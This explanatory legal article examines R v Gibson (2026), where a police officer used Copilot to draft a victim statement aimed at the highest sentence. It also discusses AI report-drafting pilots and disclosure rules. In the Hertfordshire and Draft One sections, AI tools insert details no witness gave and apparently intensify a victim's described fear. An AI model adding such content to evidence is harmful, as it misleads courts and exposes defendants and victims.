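# The police officer who used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim personal statement: R v Gibson (2026)

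## How a victim's statement reaches the sentencing judge

*R v Jerome Gibson* is a criminal case that the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided on 22 September 2026. It concerns a victim personal statement (VPS), a victim's own account of how a crime has affected them, which the judge may consider at sentencing. In *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) describe how a police officer gave the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and told it to write a statement that would get the highest sentence. The court condemned the officer's actions but found that the statement had not lengthened the sentence.

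That pairing can look odd. It follows fairly directly from rules on victims' statements and on sentence appeals that are much older than Copilot.

### Purpose and sources of the rules

Courts in England and Wales have received victim personal statements (VPSs) since 2001. The leading judgment on them is the Court of Appeal's *Perkins & Ors v R* (2013), usually cited as *R v Perkins*, which decided three unrelated appeals. A sentencing court must consider the harm an offence caused, and the judges described the VPS as a practical way to ensure that the court has evidence of that harm from the victim. A statement can also show that a victim needs support or protection, though the judges treated that as incidental to sentencing.

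The right to make a victim personal statement (VPS) is the seventh right in the *Code of Practice for Victims of Crime in England and Wales*, known as the Victims' Code. The Code is statutory guidance on the services that police, prosecutors and courts owe to victims, and it has included this right since 2013, according to the Sentencing Academy's *Victim Personal Statements*. Section 9.5 of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Criminal Practice Directions 2023 as amended July 24* (2024) guides judges on how to handle a statement in court.

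The rulings in *Perkins* still hold under the present practice direction, although the judges were working from an earlier one. The present sentencing chapter replaced part of a 2015 set, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Summary of New Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023), and some of the wording has changed. The prosecution once had to serve a VPS on the defence "prior to sentence" and now has to do so "in good time". There is also now a separate paragraph on cross-examination of the victim, which the judges in *Perkins* had spelled out themselves. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) covers animals in court and expert reports and does not change section 9.5. The government's list of amendments, in *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025 and Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, included nothing later when officials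 updated it in December 2025.

The current text of the Code dates from January 2025, and the government has consulted on a replacement that would, among other changes, rename the VPS a "Victim Impact Statement". In a Commons exchange on 19 May, recorded in Hansard's *Victims Code* (2026), the justice minister Catherine Atkinson said that the consultation had closed and that officials were considering nearly 200 responses before finalising the new code.

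### Taking the statement

The victim alone decides whether to make a VPS. Under the Practice Directions, nobody should put pressure on the victim, and the court should draw no conclusion if there is no statement. The Court of Appeal in *Perkins* was worried that victims might think a judge would play down the crime if they didn't make one. In one of the appeals, Robert Perkins had abused three sisters when they were children. One sister made no statement because she found the process too distressing, but the longest of the three component sentences was for the offences against her. Roberts and Manikis found in a 2011 report for the victims' commissioner, which the court cited, that only a minority of victims submit a statement and that most of those who do seem to benefit.

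The police normally offer victims the chance to make a victim personal statement (VPS) when they take their account of the crime, but a victim can make one at any time before sentence. The Victims' Code advises that many people do best to wait until the police have charged someone, because the effects of the crime may be clearer by then.

The Code gives victims a right to explain the effects "in your own words", but a police officer usually writes them down, according to *Victim personal statements*, a guide by the charity Victim Support. Dolan and Hill point out that no rule requires witnesses to draft their own statements, and that officers properly write them from what a witness tells them. Many statements include a line explaining that the officer took the account over the phone and read it back.

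To make the statement their own, the victim must read it or hear it read, then adopt it as true and sign it. The text must reflect the victim's own uninfluenced evidence. A government leaflet, *Making a Victim Personal Statement*, warns victims that they will have to sign a declaration that the contents are true to the best of their knowledge. After signing, the victim cannot change or withdraw the statement and can only make a further one. A lot therefore depends on one read-through by someone who may be upset and has probably never seen a legal document of this kind.

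### A statement is evidence

The Victims' Code describes a VPS as "different from a witness statement", but the Practice Directions require the evidence in it to be in a witness statement, unless it comes in an expert's report. The wording is confusing, but the two documents are compatible because a VPS differs from an ordinary witness statement in subject, not in legal form. An ordinary witness statement covers what happened during the crime, and a VPS covers what the crime did to the victim afterwards. Both are written accounts of facts that a witness signs as true and that a court can use as evidence. Their legal form comes from section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, which allows a court to accept a signed statement in place of live testimony, provided that the other side has seen it and has not objected.

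The Court of Appeal in *Perkins* concluded from this that the prosecution is responsible for presenting evidence that a court can properly receive, even though the words may be the victim's. The prosecution must give the statement to the defence early enough for the lawyers to take their client's instructions and object to any part of it. The court also said that the defence may cross-examine the victim on the contents, and that a VPS can trigger disclosure, which is the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that might undermine the prosecution case or help the defence. An interview in which the victim said something milder than the VPS would be an obvious example of such material.

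The defence in Perkins's own case received the statements on the morning of the sentencing hearing, after the court had called the case on. The appeal judges said that late service was wrong in principle and "must stop."

In another of the three appeals, a sentence in a VPS became a ground for challenging the conviction. An intruder with a rifle had attacked Keith Lauder at home. Lauder told the jury that he had not recognised the man at the time, and the jury convicted Ronnie Hall, whose daughter lived next door. A week later Lauder made a VPS that included the words "I did know that he was the father of the girl next door". Hall's lawyer argued that this proved Lauder had lied at the trial, and that the conviction was therefore unsafe. The judges disagreed. They thought that, in context, Lauder meant only that he had once met the man whom the jury had by then convicted. But they accepted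 that a court could not simply ignore a VPS that was truly inconsistent with the victim's evidence at trial.

### What a judge may take from it

The judge reads the victim personal statement before passing sentence and decides whether it is read aloud in court, following the victim's preference unless there is good reason not to. The judge gives the statement the same weight whether or not it is read aloud.

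Under the Practice Directions, a judge needs evidence to find that a crime harmed its victim in a particular way, unless the harm can be inferred from the nature or circumstances of the crime. A judge can infer, for example, that a robbery at knifepoint was frightening. In *Regina v Perks*, an appeal from 2000, the court added that courts should be careful with a victim's evidence when the defence has no way of challenging it. Judges do not need an expert's report to find that a victim has suffered psychological harm. They treat this as a question of fact and may decide it from the VPS, so in some cases the statement will be most of the evidence of that harm.

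Victims' opinions about the sentence should not be in the statement, and if they are, nobody should refer to them and the court should ignore them. The Sentencing Council's guidance for judges and magistrates, *Victim personal statements*, has the same rule. The reasoning goes back to *Nunn*, a 1996 case that the judges in *Perkins* quoted at length. Nunn had killed a close friend by dangerous driving after drinking. The friend's mother and one sister begged the court for mercy, partly because the sentence was making their own grief harder to bear. The father and the other sister disagreed. If the court had followed either side, the sentence would have depended on which relative it listened to, and in general merciful families would produce shorter sentences than vengeful ones. The court also feared that victims would come under pressure to take part in a decision that many of them would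 find painful.

In *Perks*, the court accepted that particular distress, or a victim's forgiveness, might affect a sentence, presumably because each can be evidence of how much harm the victim is living with. There is also political pressure to change what victims may say. A House of Lords amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), proposed that victims should be able to say "anything they wish about the defendant", within limits, while courts would disregard prejudicial comments.

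Police officers have had notice of this since 2010, when the Court of Appeal warned that people who arrange these statements must take care not to give victims an unrealistic view of their purpose (solicitors' case note, LCCSA, *R v David Hammon: R v Robert Whitmill (2010)*). The rule is easiest to apply to a line such as "he should get ten years". It is much harder to apply to a statement that asks for nothing but that someone has written entirely to persuade the judge to pass a harsher sentence.

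### Harm categories and sentence appeals

A VPS can affect the length of a sentence mainly through the sentencing guidelines, which the Sentencing Council writes and judges must follow unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. A typical guideline works like a grid. The judge first assesses culpability, or how blameworthy the offender was, by considering factors such as whether he planned the crime or used a weapon. The judge then assesses how much harm the crime did and assigns it to a harm category. Together, the levels of culpability and harm determine the starting point and the range of sentences around it. The judge adjusts the sentence for aggravating and mitigating features, and then usually reduces it for a guilty plea. Evidence in a VPS can affect the choice of harm category, and a move of one category can mean a considerably higher starting point. However, the choice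 of category does not always make much difference to the final sentence. In Billy Bennett's appeal, which the Court of Appeal heard together with Perkins's, counsel argued over whether a rape belonged in the middle or the upper category of an older guideline. The judges found the argument "something of a distraction", since serious features could lead to much the same sentence from either category.

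An offender who wants a shorter sentence from the Court of Appeal first needs permission to appeal, normally from a single judge. He must then show that the sentence was wrong in principle or manifestly excessive. The appeal is not a re-hearing, so the court will not reduce a sentence merely because it might have chosen a somewhat lower figure. The judges considered Bennett's nine-year sentence to be at the high end of the appropriate range, and his appeal failed. Perkins's appeal is closer to what happened in *Gibson*. Besides the late statements, the sentencing judge in his case had altered the sentence at an unlisted hearing that Perkins did not attend. The appeal judges criticised both faults but upheld the twelve-year term because it was not manifestly excessive. An offender who proves that something went wrong with a VPS must therefore also show that it left him with a sentence he should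 not have received.

### Copilot, and three ways to write down the same words

Copilot runs on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A user can upload a document, such as an interview transcript, and type an instruction, known as a prompt, and the program generates a new text from both. Most of the content comes from the transcript, and the prompt sets the purpose, length and tone, so asking for a plain summary will produce a very different document from asking for a moving speech, even with the same interview. The result may contain exact quotations and fair paraphrase, but it may also contain details that appear nowhere in the transcript. These details read as smoothly as the rest, so someone has to compare the two documents line by line to find them.

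Suppose a woman tells an officer after a burglary, "I'm not sleeping great, to be honest. I check the back door, like, three or four times. My sister's been stopping over." An officer who records her words writes down exactly what she said.

An officer who tidies a victim's words might write: "I am not sleeping well. I check the back door three or four times before bed. My sister has been staying with me." This version is easier to read, and few people would object to it. But the victim did not mention bedtime. The officer guessed that detail, probably correctly, and the read-through gives the victim a chance to correct it if it is wrong.

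Now suppose the statement reads: "Night after night I lie awake in terror, a prisoner in the home I once loved. He has stolen a peace of mind that I will never get back." The prisoner and the once-loved home are rhetoric, but "night after night", "terror" and "never" are factual claims about how severe and lasting the harm is, which the judge has to decide when choosing a harm category. This version also omits the sister, the one person who could have confirmed any of it. The victim might sign it sincerely, and if the officer had asked whether she lay awake frightened, she might have said yes. But the officer did not ask, and if the defence cross-examined her on "never", she would have to defend a claim she had not made.

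## What the officer asked Copilot to write and what the courts decided

Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm (really serious injury) under section 20 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, threatening someone with a bladed article under section 52 of the Offensive Weapons Act 2019, and two offences of criminal damage. The judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. These details, and the ones that follow, come from the commentary by Dolan and Hill, not directly from the judgment.

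Section 20 applies to an attacker who causes really serious injury without necessarily intending that level of harm. An attacker who intends it commits a more serious offence under section 18 of the same Act. Section 52 covers threats made in a private place, such as a house, in a way that creates an immediate risk of serious physical harm. The maximum sentence is five years under section 20 and four under section 52. Dolan and Hill do not say how the judge divided the 44 months among the offences, or how much the guilty pleas reduced the sentence.

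Gibson admitted the offences, so there was no trial, where a sentencing judge usually sees the victim answer questions and gets some idea of how she talks. After a guilty plea, the judge works mostly from documents and what the lawyers say about them, and so has less to compare an overwritten statement with.

Gibson then asked the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge his sentence. One of his grounds was that the prosecution had relied at sentencing on a VPS that a police officer had prepared using AI. Dolan and Hill do not describe his other grounds or their outcome.

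### The prompt

The officer had apparently uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". Unlike a request for an accurate summary, which is met once the summary covers what the victim said, this instruction sets no limit. Any writer following it, human or machine, has a reason to choose the stronger of any two words and to leave out whatever is dull or reassuring.

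The officer wanted "a focus on the knife offence". His reasons are unknown, but this was probably the offence where a VPS could most raise the judge's assessment of harm. A serious injury normally leaves medical notes and photographs, and criminal damage leaves a broken object or a repair bill, but a threat with a knife may leave no physical trace. The harm is largely the victim's fear, and the best evidence of that is usually what she says about it.

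He also wanted the statement to feature "the abuse as a whole", a loose phrase for a sentencing document. A judge can sentence an offender only for crimes the offender has admitted, been convicted of, or asked the court to take into consideration. Background can matter because it may explain why a threat frightened someone so badly. But a victim's interview may also contain allegations that never became charges, and the instructions that Dolan and Hill quote did not distinguish those allegations from the four offences. Their account does not make clear whether any uncharged conduct got into the finished statement.

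The officer then asked Copilot for a statement written so that it "meets the higher harm category for sentencing", and he quoted from the sentencing guideline. A judge is supposed to decide the category from the evidence of harm, but the officer started with the category he wanted and asked for evidence to fit it.

Quoting the guideline probably made this more effective. Guidelines list the features that put a case in a higher category, which for threats with a blade include serious alarm or distress. A language model that has both the list and the transcript can easily describe the victim's experience in the list's terms. A close match between the statement and the guideline would show only that Copilot had followed its instructions, but a judge who noticed it might reasonably take it as a sign that the case belonged in the upper category.

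Dolan and Hill point out that lawyers may check a witness's draft for completeness and suggest further matters to cover if it leaves out a relevant factual issue. An officer who saw that distress affected the harm category could likewise have used the guideline properly, by going back to the victim and asking how she had been since the attack. Her answer might or might not have put the case in the higher category. The officer instead asked Copilot to supply the answer, which ruled out one that didn't support the higher category.

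Finally, the officer told Copilot that its goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" and to produce the most "tear-jerking" VPS, one that would "make a judge or reader weep". Lee used the weeping reader in the subtitle of *Will AI Replace Lawyers?*, though the request for the highest sentence is arguably worse. A judge can ignore such a request when it appears in a VPS, but this one was in the instructions to Copilot, so the judge could see only the style it produced.

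The demand also came from the officer. Nothing in Dolan and Hill's account suggests that the victim asked for the longest possible sentence or for a statement that would make people cry. In the passages they quote, the officer did not ask Copilot to keep to the interview, preserve the victim's phrasing or mark anything it added.

### What the judge took from the statement

The statement drew on what the victim had said in her interview, but the Court of Appeal remarked that it read very much as an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy. Dolan and Hill do not reproduce the statement in their commentary, so readers cannot compare it with the transcript to see how much was embellished. The court's description closely fits the prompt, though, because an advocate chooses and arranges facts to get a result, and the officer had specified the result.

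Courts objected to this kind of writing before Copilot existed. Dolan and Hill compare *Gibson* with *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris* (2013), a civil case in which Mr Justice Briggs criticised a witness statement that was in effect advocacy. He complained of a trend towards filling such statements with argument and commentary, and held that those parts were an abuse and should be struck out.

According to Dolan and Hill, the judge who sentenced Gibson seems to have recognised the VPS as rhetoric and relied on only two facts from it: that Gibson had worn a balaclava, and that the victim feared he intended to kill her. Dolan and Hill do not say that the judge knew about Copilot. The judge could have recognised the rhetoric without knowing its source, since people also write overheated statements without software.

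The balaclava is an odd detail to find in a VPS. It concerns how Gibson committed the crime, not how the crime later affected the victim, and would normally belong in her account of the attack. The officer gave Copilot an interview to work from, which may explain why the detail appears. Police interview victims mainly to find out what happened, so an interview may contain very little about the following weeks and months, which a VPS is meant to cover. If this one contained little about later effects, the officer was asking Copilot for a great deal of feeling without giving it much of the relevant information.

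The victim's fear is more clearly a matter for a VPS, though the judge could make only limited use of it. Her belief that Gibson meant to kill her is evidence of how frightening the attack was. It does not prove that he meant to, and he had not admitted any offence that requires such an intention. Even without a VPS, a judge could infer that the person he threatened was very frightened, because by pleading guilty under section 52 Gibson had accepted that he threatened someone with a blade and created an immediate risk of serious physical harm.

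### Why the ground of appeal failed

The Court of Appeal agreed with Gibson in strong terms that the VPS was improper, but that did not shorten his sentence. An appeal against sentence is about whether the sentence was wrong, so the court had to decide whether the statement had added anything to the 44 months.

The court began with the two details the sentencing judge had used, the balaclava and the fear of being killed. The victim had described both in her interview, so the court was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them. If it had, Gibson would have had a much better case, because the judge would have sentenced him partly for things no witness had said.

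So an honest VPS written from the same interview could have given the judge the same two facts. The judge's reasons did not rely on the rest of the document. The court therefore held that the improperly generated statement had not increased the sentence, and it rejected this ground.

The reasoning is sound if the judge's reasons fully explain what affected the sentence. Appeal courts usually assume this, and would find it hard to operate otherwise. But it means that the result depended a good deal on this particular judge, who apparently saw through the style and picked out two facts that could be checked. If the judge had instead quoted a line about the victim's permanent terror that was nowhere in the transcript, and used it to choose the harm category, the court's own method would have pointed towards a different result, at least if the higher category had led to a longer sentence.

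Dolan and Hill do not say which harm category the judge chose. The judge may have chosen the higher one because of the victim's real fear. If so, the officer's embellishments were unnecessary as well as improper, and their only effect was to give Gibson a ground of appeal.

### How the prompt came to light, and what the victim and prosecutors knew

Dolan and Hill write that the Court of Appeal issued its warning after "discovering" what the officer had done, but they do not explain how anyone found out. Gibson's side must have known by the time the ground of appeal was argued. Dolan and Hill quote the officer's instructions directly, so somebody must have kept or recovered a record of them. That record could have come from the officer, a police check of Copilot use or prosecutors meeting their duty of disclosure. The commentary does not indicate which.

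Dolan and Hill also do not say whether the victim read or signed the statement. If she signed it, she put her name to a text that an officer had designed to make people cry, perhaps without knowing how he had made it. If she did not sign it, the prosecution relied on a document that was not properly her evidence.

Dolan and Hill also do not say whether anyone at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, knew that Copilot had written the VPS that prosecutors put before the sentencing judge. They mention no defence objection at the sentencing hearing. A prosecutor who compared the statement with the interview might have noticed the difference in tone, but could not have seen the prompt in the statement itself.

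### The court's condemnation

The Court of Appeal called the officer's use of AI to generate the statement "deplorable". It told the police never to produce a witness statement "of any kind in this way", so the warning covers VPSs and also accounts of events that can help to convict people. It added that nobody should rely on a statement "prepared in this way" in criminal proceedings. This applies to prosecutors as well as police, since prosecutors decide what evidence to put before a court. In the passages Dolan and Hill quote, the judges made no exception for a statement that the victim had later read and signed.

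By then the officer was no longer on frontline duties and was under investigation over his conduct in this case and others. Dolan and Hill name neither him nor his force. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) and TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* separately report similar allegations in Derbyshire, but the similarity is not enough to identify him as the officer in either report. The court's findings concern the statement in Gibson's case, and any wrongdoing in the other cases remains an allegation.

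The scope of the court's ban depends heavily on the words "in this way". The officer had let software compose a victim's evidence, and he had also set out to get the longest sentence he could. The court condemned the two together in the quoted remarks, which do not settle whether the ban also covers an officer who uses Copilot only to tidy a victim's own account.

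## The view that the officer's purpose was the wrong and AI drafting can be allowed under rules

Dolan and Hill would probably allow an officer to use Copilot just to tidy a victim's own account. They think the court was criticising the officer for corrupting the evidence, which he happened to do with AI. In their view, AI can perhaps be useful and save time when people use it properly, but they describe using it to create a witness statement "with the purpose of influencing the proceedings" as wholly unacceptable.

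The officer's purpose can't be all that was wrong, since prosecutors also want to influence the proceedings, and a victim who makes a VPS may too. His purpose mattered because he pursued it in a document that should contain only the victim's evidence. Besides the usual reading and signing, Dolan and Hill require a proper statement to keep to the witness's own factual account, without unauthorised opinions or argument.

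None of the requirements on that list depends on who or what typed the words. A Copilot draft could meet them all, and writing by hand would not guarantee that an officer's statement met any of them. The statement in *Gibson* was flawed before the victim could have seen it, because the officer had asked for whatever would get the highest sentence.

The best support for Dolan and Hill's view is *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris*, where Mr Justice Briggs held that argument should be struck out of a witness statement. The case did not involve AI, and a ban on software would not have prevented that misuse of a witness statement.

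The comparison works less well for the remedy. Argument in a civil witness statement is often in separate sentences, such as a paragraph about what a letter really meant, and a judge can strike out that paragraph and keep the facts. But if a victim said she was scared and her VPS describes her as paralysed by terror, the fact and the advocacy are in the same few words, and striking them out removes both.

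### The Kent officer who wrote the statement first

A case from Kent is a better test because it involved a victim and a statement that a police officer had largely written himself. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, published its account in April 2026. The IOPC's *Officer’s actions examined after contact with a vulnerable victim of domestic abuse* (2026) does not mention AI.

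In February 2021, Kent Police urgently needed a statement from a woman who had reported harassment and witness intimidation by a man who was in prison on remand and had applied for bail. An officer phoned her and arranged for her to come to the police station, but he drafted a four-page statement for her before she got there. He emailed her a copy and asked her to note anything she wanted to change or add. They then spent several hours at the station working on it.

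The woman's mother later complained that the officer had added things to the statement without her daughter's consent. The woman had to amend much of the text to make it her own, and her former partner's trial collapsed because the statement went into evidence. The IOPC also looked at statements the officer had taken by phone from a social worker and a domestic violence adviser. Both said they had not added the electronic signatures on their statements and had not agreed, or could not remember agreeing, to anyone else adding them.

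The IOPC concluded that the officer had a case to answer for gross misconduct, for falsifying the woman's statement and for inappropriate contact with her. The CPS authorised charges of misconduct in public office and forgery, then dropped them because there was no realistic prospect of conviction. In July 2024 the officer lost his job over separate matters relating to fraud, so the misconduct hearing about the statements never took place. No court or misconduct panel has decided whether he falsified anything.

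The case supports Dolan and Hill in that a statement can go badly wrong without any software. It also shows a gap in their argument. The IOPC left open whether the officer had embellished the statement or had "unwittingly" created difficulties by preparing so much of it in advance. If he did so unwittingly, his purpose may have been innocent, but the trial still collapsed. Rules that only prohibited bad motives would not have covered this. The rules also need to require the officer to ask the victim before drafting.

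### Why police forces want help with drafting

Derbyshire's police commissioner has made a practical argument for using AI. Bisknell (2026), in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*, reported on 10 September that the commissioner saw AI as a global threat but thought the cash-strapped force had "no choice" but to use it to meet demand. The commissioner was talking about AI in general, and the argument justifies AI drafting only if it saves work.

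The closest English evidence comes from Hertfordshire, where the police tried a tool called ADA on interviews with domestic abuse victims. In the pilot, as Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) describe it in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, an officer interviewed the victim over a video link. The software transcribed the audio and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then checked and edited the draft, and the victim read and signed the final version.

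The workload behind the pilot was heavy. Hertfordshire received 40,558 domestic abuse calls in 2023 and 2024, and each incident that officers attended in person took an average of over four hours of officer time. Officers liked being able to look at the victim instead of typing. One who normally took three or four pages of notes needed less than a page with ADA. Another officer doubted that any victim had ever complained about a lack of eye contact.

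An officer with dyslexia gained the most from ADA. Typing notes had always drawn this officer's attention away from the witness, and ADA removed that problem and saved what the officer called a "huge" amount of time. Victims who struggle to write could plausibly benefit too, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird did not interview victims, so this is untested. A victim who reads poorly or speaks little English already depends on an officer's prose, and software working from a recording would at least start from what the victim said instead of an officer's notes of it.

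One of the officers also said that an officer would write the VPS "in a certain way" to get the emotion across, and that the AI couldn't because it wouldn't know the person had been upset. Another asked victims near the end of the interview how the incident had affected them and made them feel, which put the answers on the recording. The second officer's method works equally well with or without AI.

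### What the rules would require

A victim's statement drafted with AI would need a declaration that AI had helped. Dolan and Hill suggest changing the statement of truth, which a witness signs. Under the two wordings they mention, the witness could either confirm that the statement is their own and that AI did not produce it, or declare that AI had assisted. Only the second wording suits a system that permits AI drafting, because a victim could not honestly sign the first if Copilot had composed the text. House of Lords committees have recently introduced a similar declaration for written evidence submitted to them. In Hertfordshire, officers told victims about the AI during the interview, and the finished statement also contained a declaration.

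Police would also have to keep the prompts and drafts. This rule is especially important if the wrong lies in the officer's purpose, because somebody must be able to find out what that purpose was. In Gibson's case the evidence of it was in the prompt. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that when a case goes to court, the prosecution has to disclose that a first version of a transcript exists and provide any amended version so that both sides can see the changes. They expected at least three extra documents per case. Keeping the recording matters as well. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes potential problems with an AI tool that social workers use to record and transcribe their notes, because the original audio isn't kept and a social worker may have to give evidence months later.

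The choice of software also matters because of confidentiality. Some coroners have issued directions on AI-generated submissions, and the example appended to Dolan and Hill's article starts with confidentiality and uploading documents into AI systems. Submissions are arguments, so these directions don't all carry over to evidence. The confidentiality concern still applies, since a victim's police interview is highly private and the officer in *Gibson* had uploaded one. The Civil Justice Council has made its own recommendations on witness statements in civil cases (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

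Finally, the victim would check the draft line by line. This rule matters most, because a declaration and an archive help only after something has gone wrong.

### Draft One and the time it saves

Most of the research on police using AI to write comes from the United States and concerns Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in April 2024. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, the officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest, and a language model writes a first version of the report. Axon says the draft includes gaps for the officer to fill and deliberate mistakes to correct. The officer must then confirm that the final report is accurate.

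Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues testing Draft One spent 82% less time on reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested this claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the template to when the report was submitted. They found no significant difference in time. A wider comparison, using a year of data and 6,084 reports, gave the same result.

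The trial's main analysis put the saving at about 30 minutes per report, but the margin of error was so wide that the figure means very little, because some reports took extremely long and distorted the average. An analysis that reduces their influence gives a saving of about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly 20% in either direction. The trial therefore comfortably rules out a saving of 82%, but it could have missed one of 10%. Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates for common offences, and that much of the time goes on entering details of people and property, which Draft One did not do for them.

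In RTI International's podcast discussion *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), the criminologist Ian Adams recalled that about half of the officers nevertheless thought the tool had saved them time, which he put down to confirmation bias. He may be right, but the average would also be zero if some officers saved time and others lost it. The Hertfordshire officers described such a split, in which those who found writing hard saved time and skilled writers spent longer correcting the draft than they would have spent writing.

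Other favourable figures also come from users or their departments. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of a different system, reports that officers claimed to save about 22 minutes per report, or 42%. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without, according to the broadcaster KQED. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but a comparison without random assignment can mislead if officers choose the software for their simpler reports. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had hoped for significant savings but gave up Draft One after a three-month trial. According to the digital rights group EFF, their deputy chief said that reviewing drafts cut into the time saved.

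The Hertfordshire pilot looks even worse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident, but they had very few real incidents to go on, and the officers were still helping to develop the tool. These results also come from early products. The version of Draft One in the New Hampshire trial ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Drafts from newer models should need less correction, but officers would still have to read them, and reading used up the time saved in Anchorage.

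### Accuracy and known errors

In a second experiment, on report quality, Adams et al. recruited 92 police supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from the randomised trial. Draft One had helped to write 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. The supervisors did not know which ones, and their guesses were no better than chance.

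The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports about the same overall but less accurate. By Adams's estimate, AI moved a typical report from the 50th percentile for accuracy to the 36th. I would treat this result cautiously, because supervisors rated six qualities, and a difference as large as the one for accuracy (p = 0.038) will fairly often appear in at least one of six by chance. All six estimates were unfavourable to AI, but the same people gave all the ratings, so the estimates are not independent evidence. The ratings also measure only how accurate a report seemed to a reader. It's more worrying that supervisors approved about 22% of reports on first reading whether or not AI had helped, so their review evidently doesn't filter out AI's particular faults.

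The best-known error is in an AI-written police report from Utah, which described an officer turning into a frog, as the technology site Techdirt recounts. The errors in Hertfordshire's log are more dangerous because they are ordinary enough to be believed. In one draft, ADA added that a man had a "known history of violence", which the victim had not mentioned. In another, it added that an aunt's house was in a quiet residential area, that the weather was clear and that nothing blocked the witness's view. None of this came from the interview. A police officer might well write a sentence like that, since witness statements often cover how well the witness could see. If the defence later proved that it had been raining, the victim would look like a liar.

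### Disclosure laws and the Maricopa warning

Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and affects decisions about detention and plea bargains. Some American states now require officers to disclose that AI helped write a report. Utah was first, and California followed in October 2025 with SB 524. Policing Insight reports that California's law also requires police agencies to keep an audit trail showing who used AI to create a report and which video and audio went into it. Before then, some police chiefs didn't know which of their reports the AI tool Draft One had written, because officers were pasting its text into the ordinary form.

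A case in Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2026 suggests that declaring the use of AI isn't enough on its own. A state trooper who had arrested a man on suspicion of drink-driving ended the report with a note that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI", a rival to Draft One, and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, could not tell whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause, the level of suspicion the court required, and released the man. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, quotes both the note and the ruling.

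The trooper's department had sensible rules. Troopers had to complete training, compare each draft with the camera footage, and verify names, times and actions, and a supervisor had to review the result, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). But the court could not tell from the note whether the trooper had followed any of these rules.

County prosecutors emailed police agencies on 10 November with advice on how to word these notes, as Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes the email's contents. The prosecutors admitted they did not yet know what judges wanted. They offered a template in which the officer declares that AI was "solely an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar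 and organisation, and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation.

Not every officer could honestly sign that, because Draft One composes the whole first version of a report, which is hard to describe as help with grammar and organisation. Two days after the email, police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the arresting officer used Draft One and acknowledged it in the report. Fenzel gave the officer's account limited weight because he had so little information about what the AI had contributed. He still found probable cause for two lesser charges. He rejected the most serious charge, aggravated assault, largely because the report described no specific threats, so The Phoenix Focal's account does not show that the use of AI led him to reject it.

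An English declaration would need to be more specific than either Arizona note. It could state, for example, that software drafted the text from a recorded interview on a given date, and that police kept the recording, the prompt and each version. A defence lawyer could then ask for them. Small forces may struggle to keep these records. About three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

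### From officers' reports to victims' statements

The American findings on time probably apply reasonably well to victims' statements, because in both cases software drafts quickly and a person then has to read the draft. If anything, a VPS should take longer to check, since both the officer and the victim have to read it.

The findings on accuracy apply less well to a VPS. An officer checking a report was at the scene and can compare the draft with memory and camera footage. An officer checking a VPS has only the victim's word for how she has been sleeping. The officer can check the draft against the interview, but only the victim can confirm that it describes her life accurately. She is also likely to be doing this for the first time, whereas a patrol officer writes reports every week.

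The American studies also don't measure exaggeration, which is the main danger in a VPS. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's Hertfordshire evaluation contains a possible example, in extracts from two statements based on the same interview, one written by an officer and one by ADA. The officer wrote that the victim did not fight back because she knew that resisting made the man angrier, while ADA wrote that she feared resisting would bring "more severe violence". The evaluation does not print the interview, so ADA's wording may be the more faithful. But if it isn't, the software made the victim's fear sound worse without anyone asking it to, and a rule about officers' purposes would not have caught the change.

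ADA also used words that victims would not. An officer remembered "insidious" appearing in the statement of a victim who had never said it. Officers worried that victims would seem less believable if they spoke quite differently in court. This was a small test of an early version, on practice transcripts and a few closed cases, so it can't show how often such problems would occur in live cases.

### Would the victim really check the draft?

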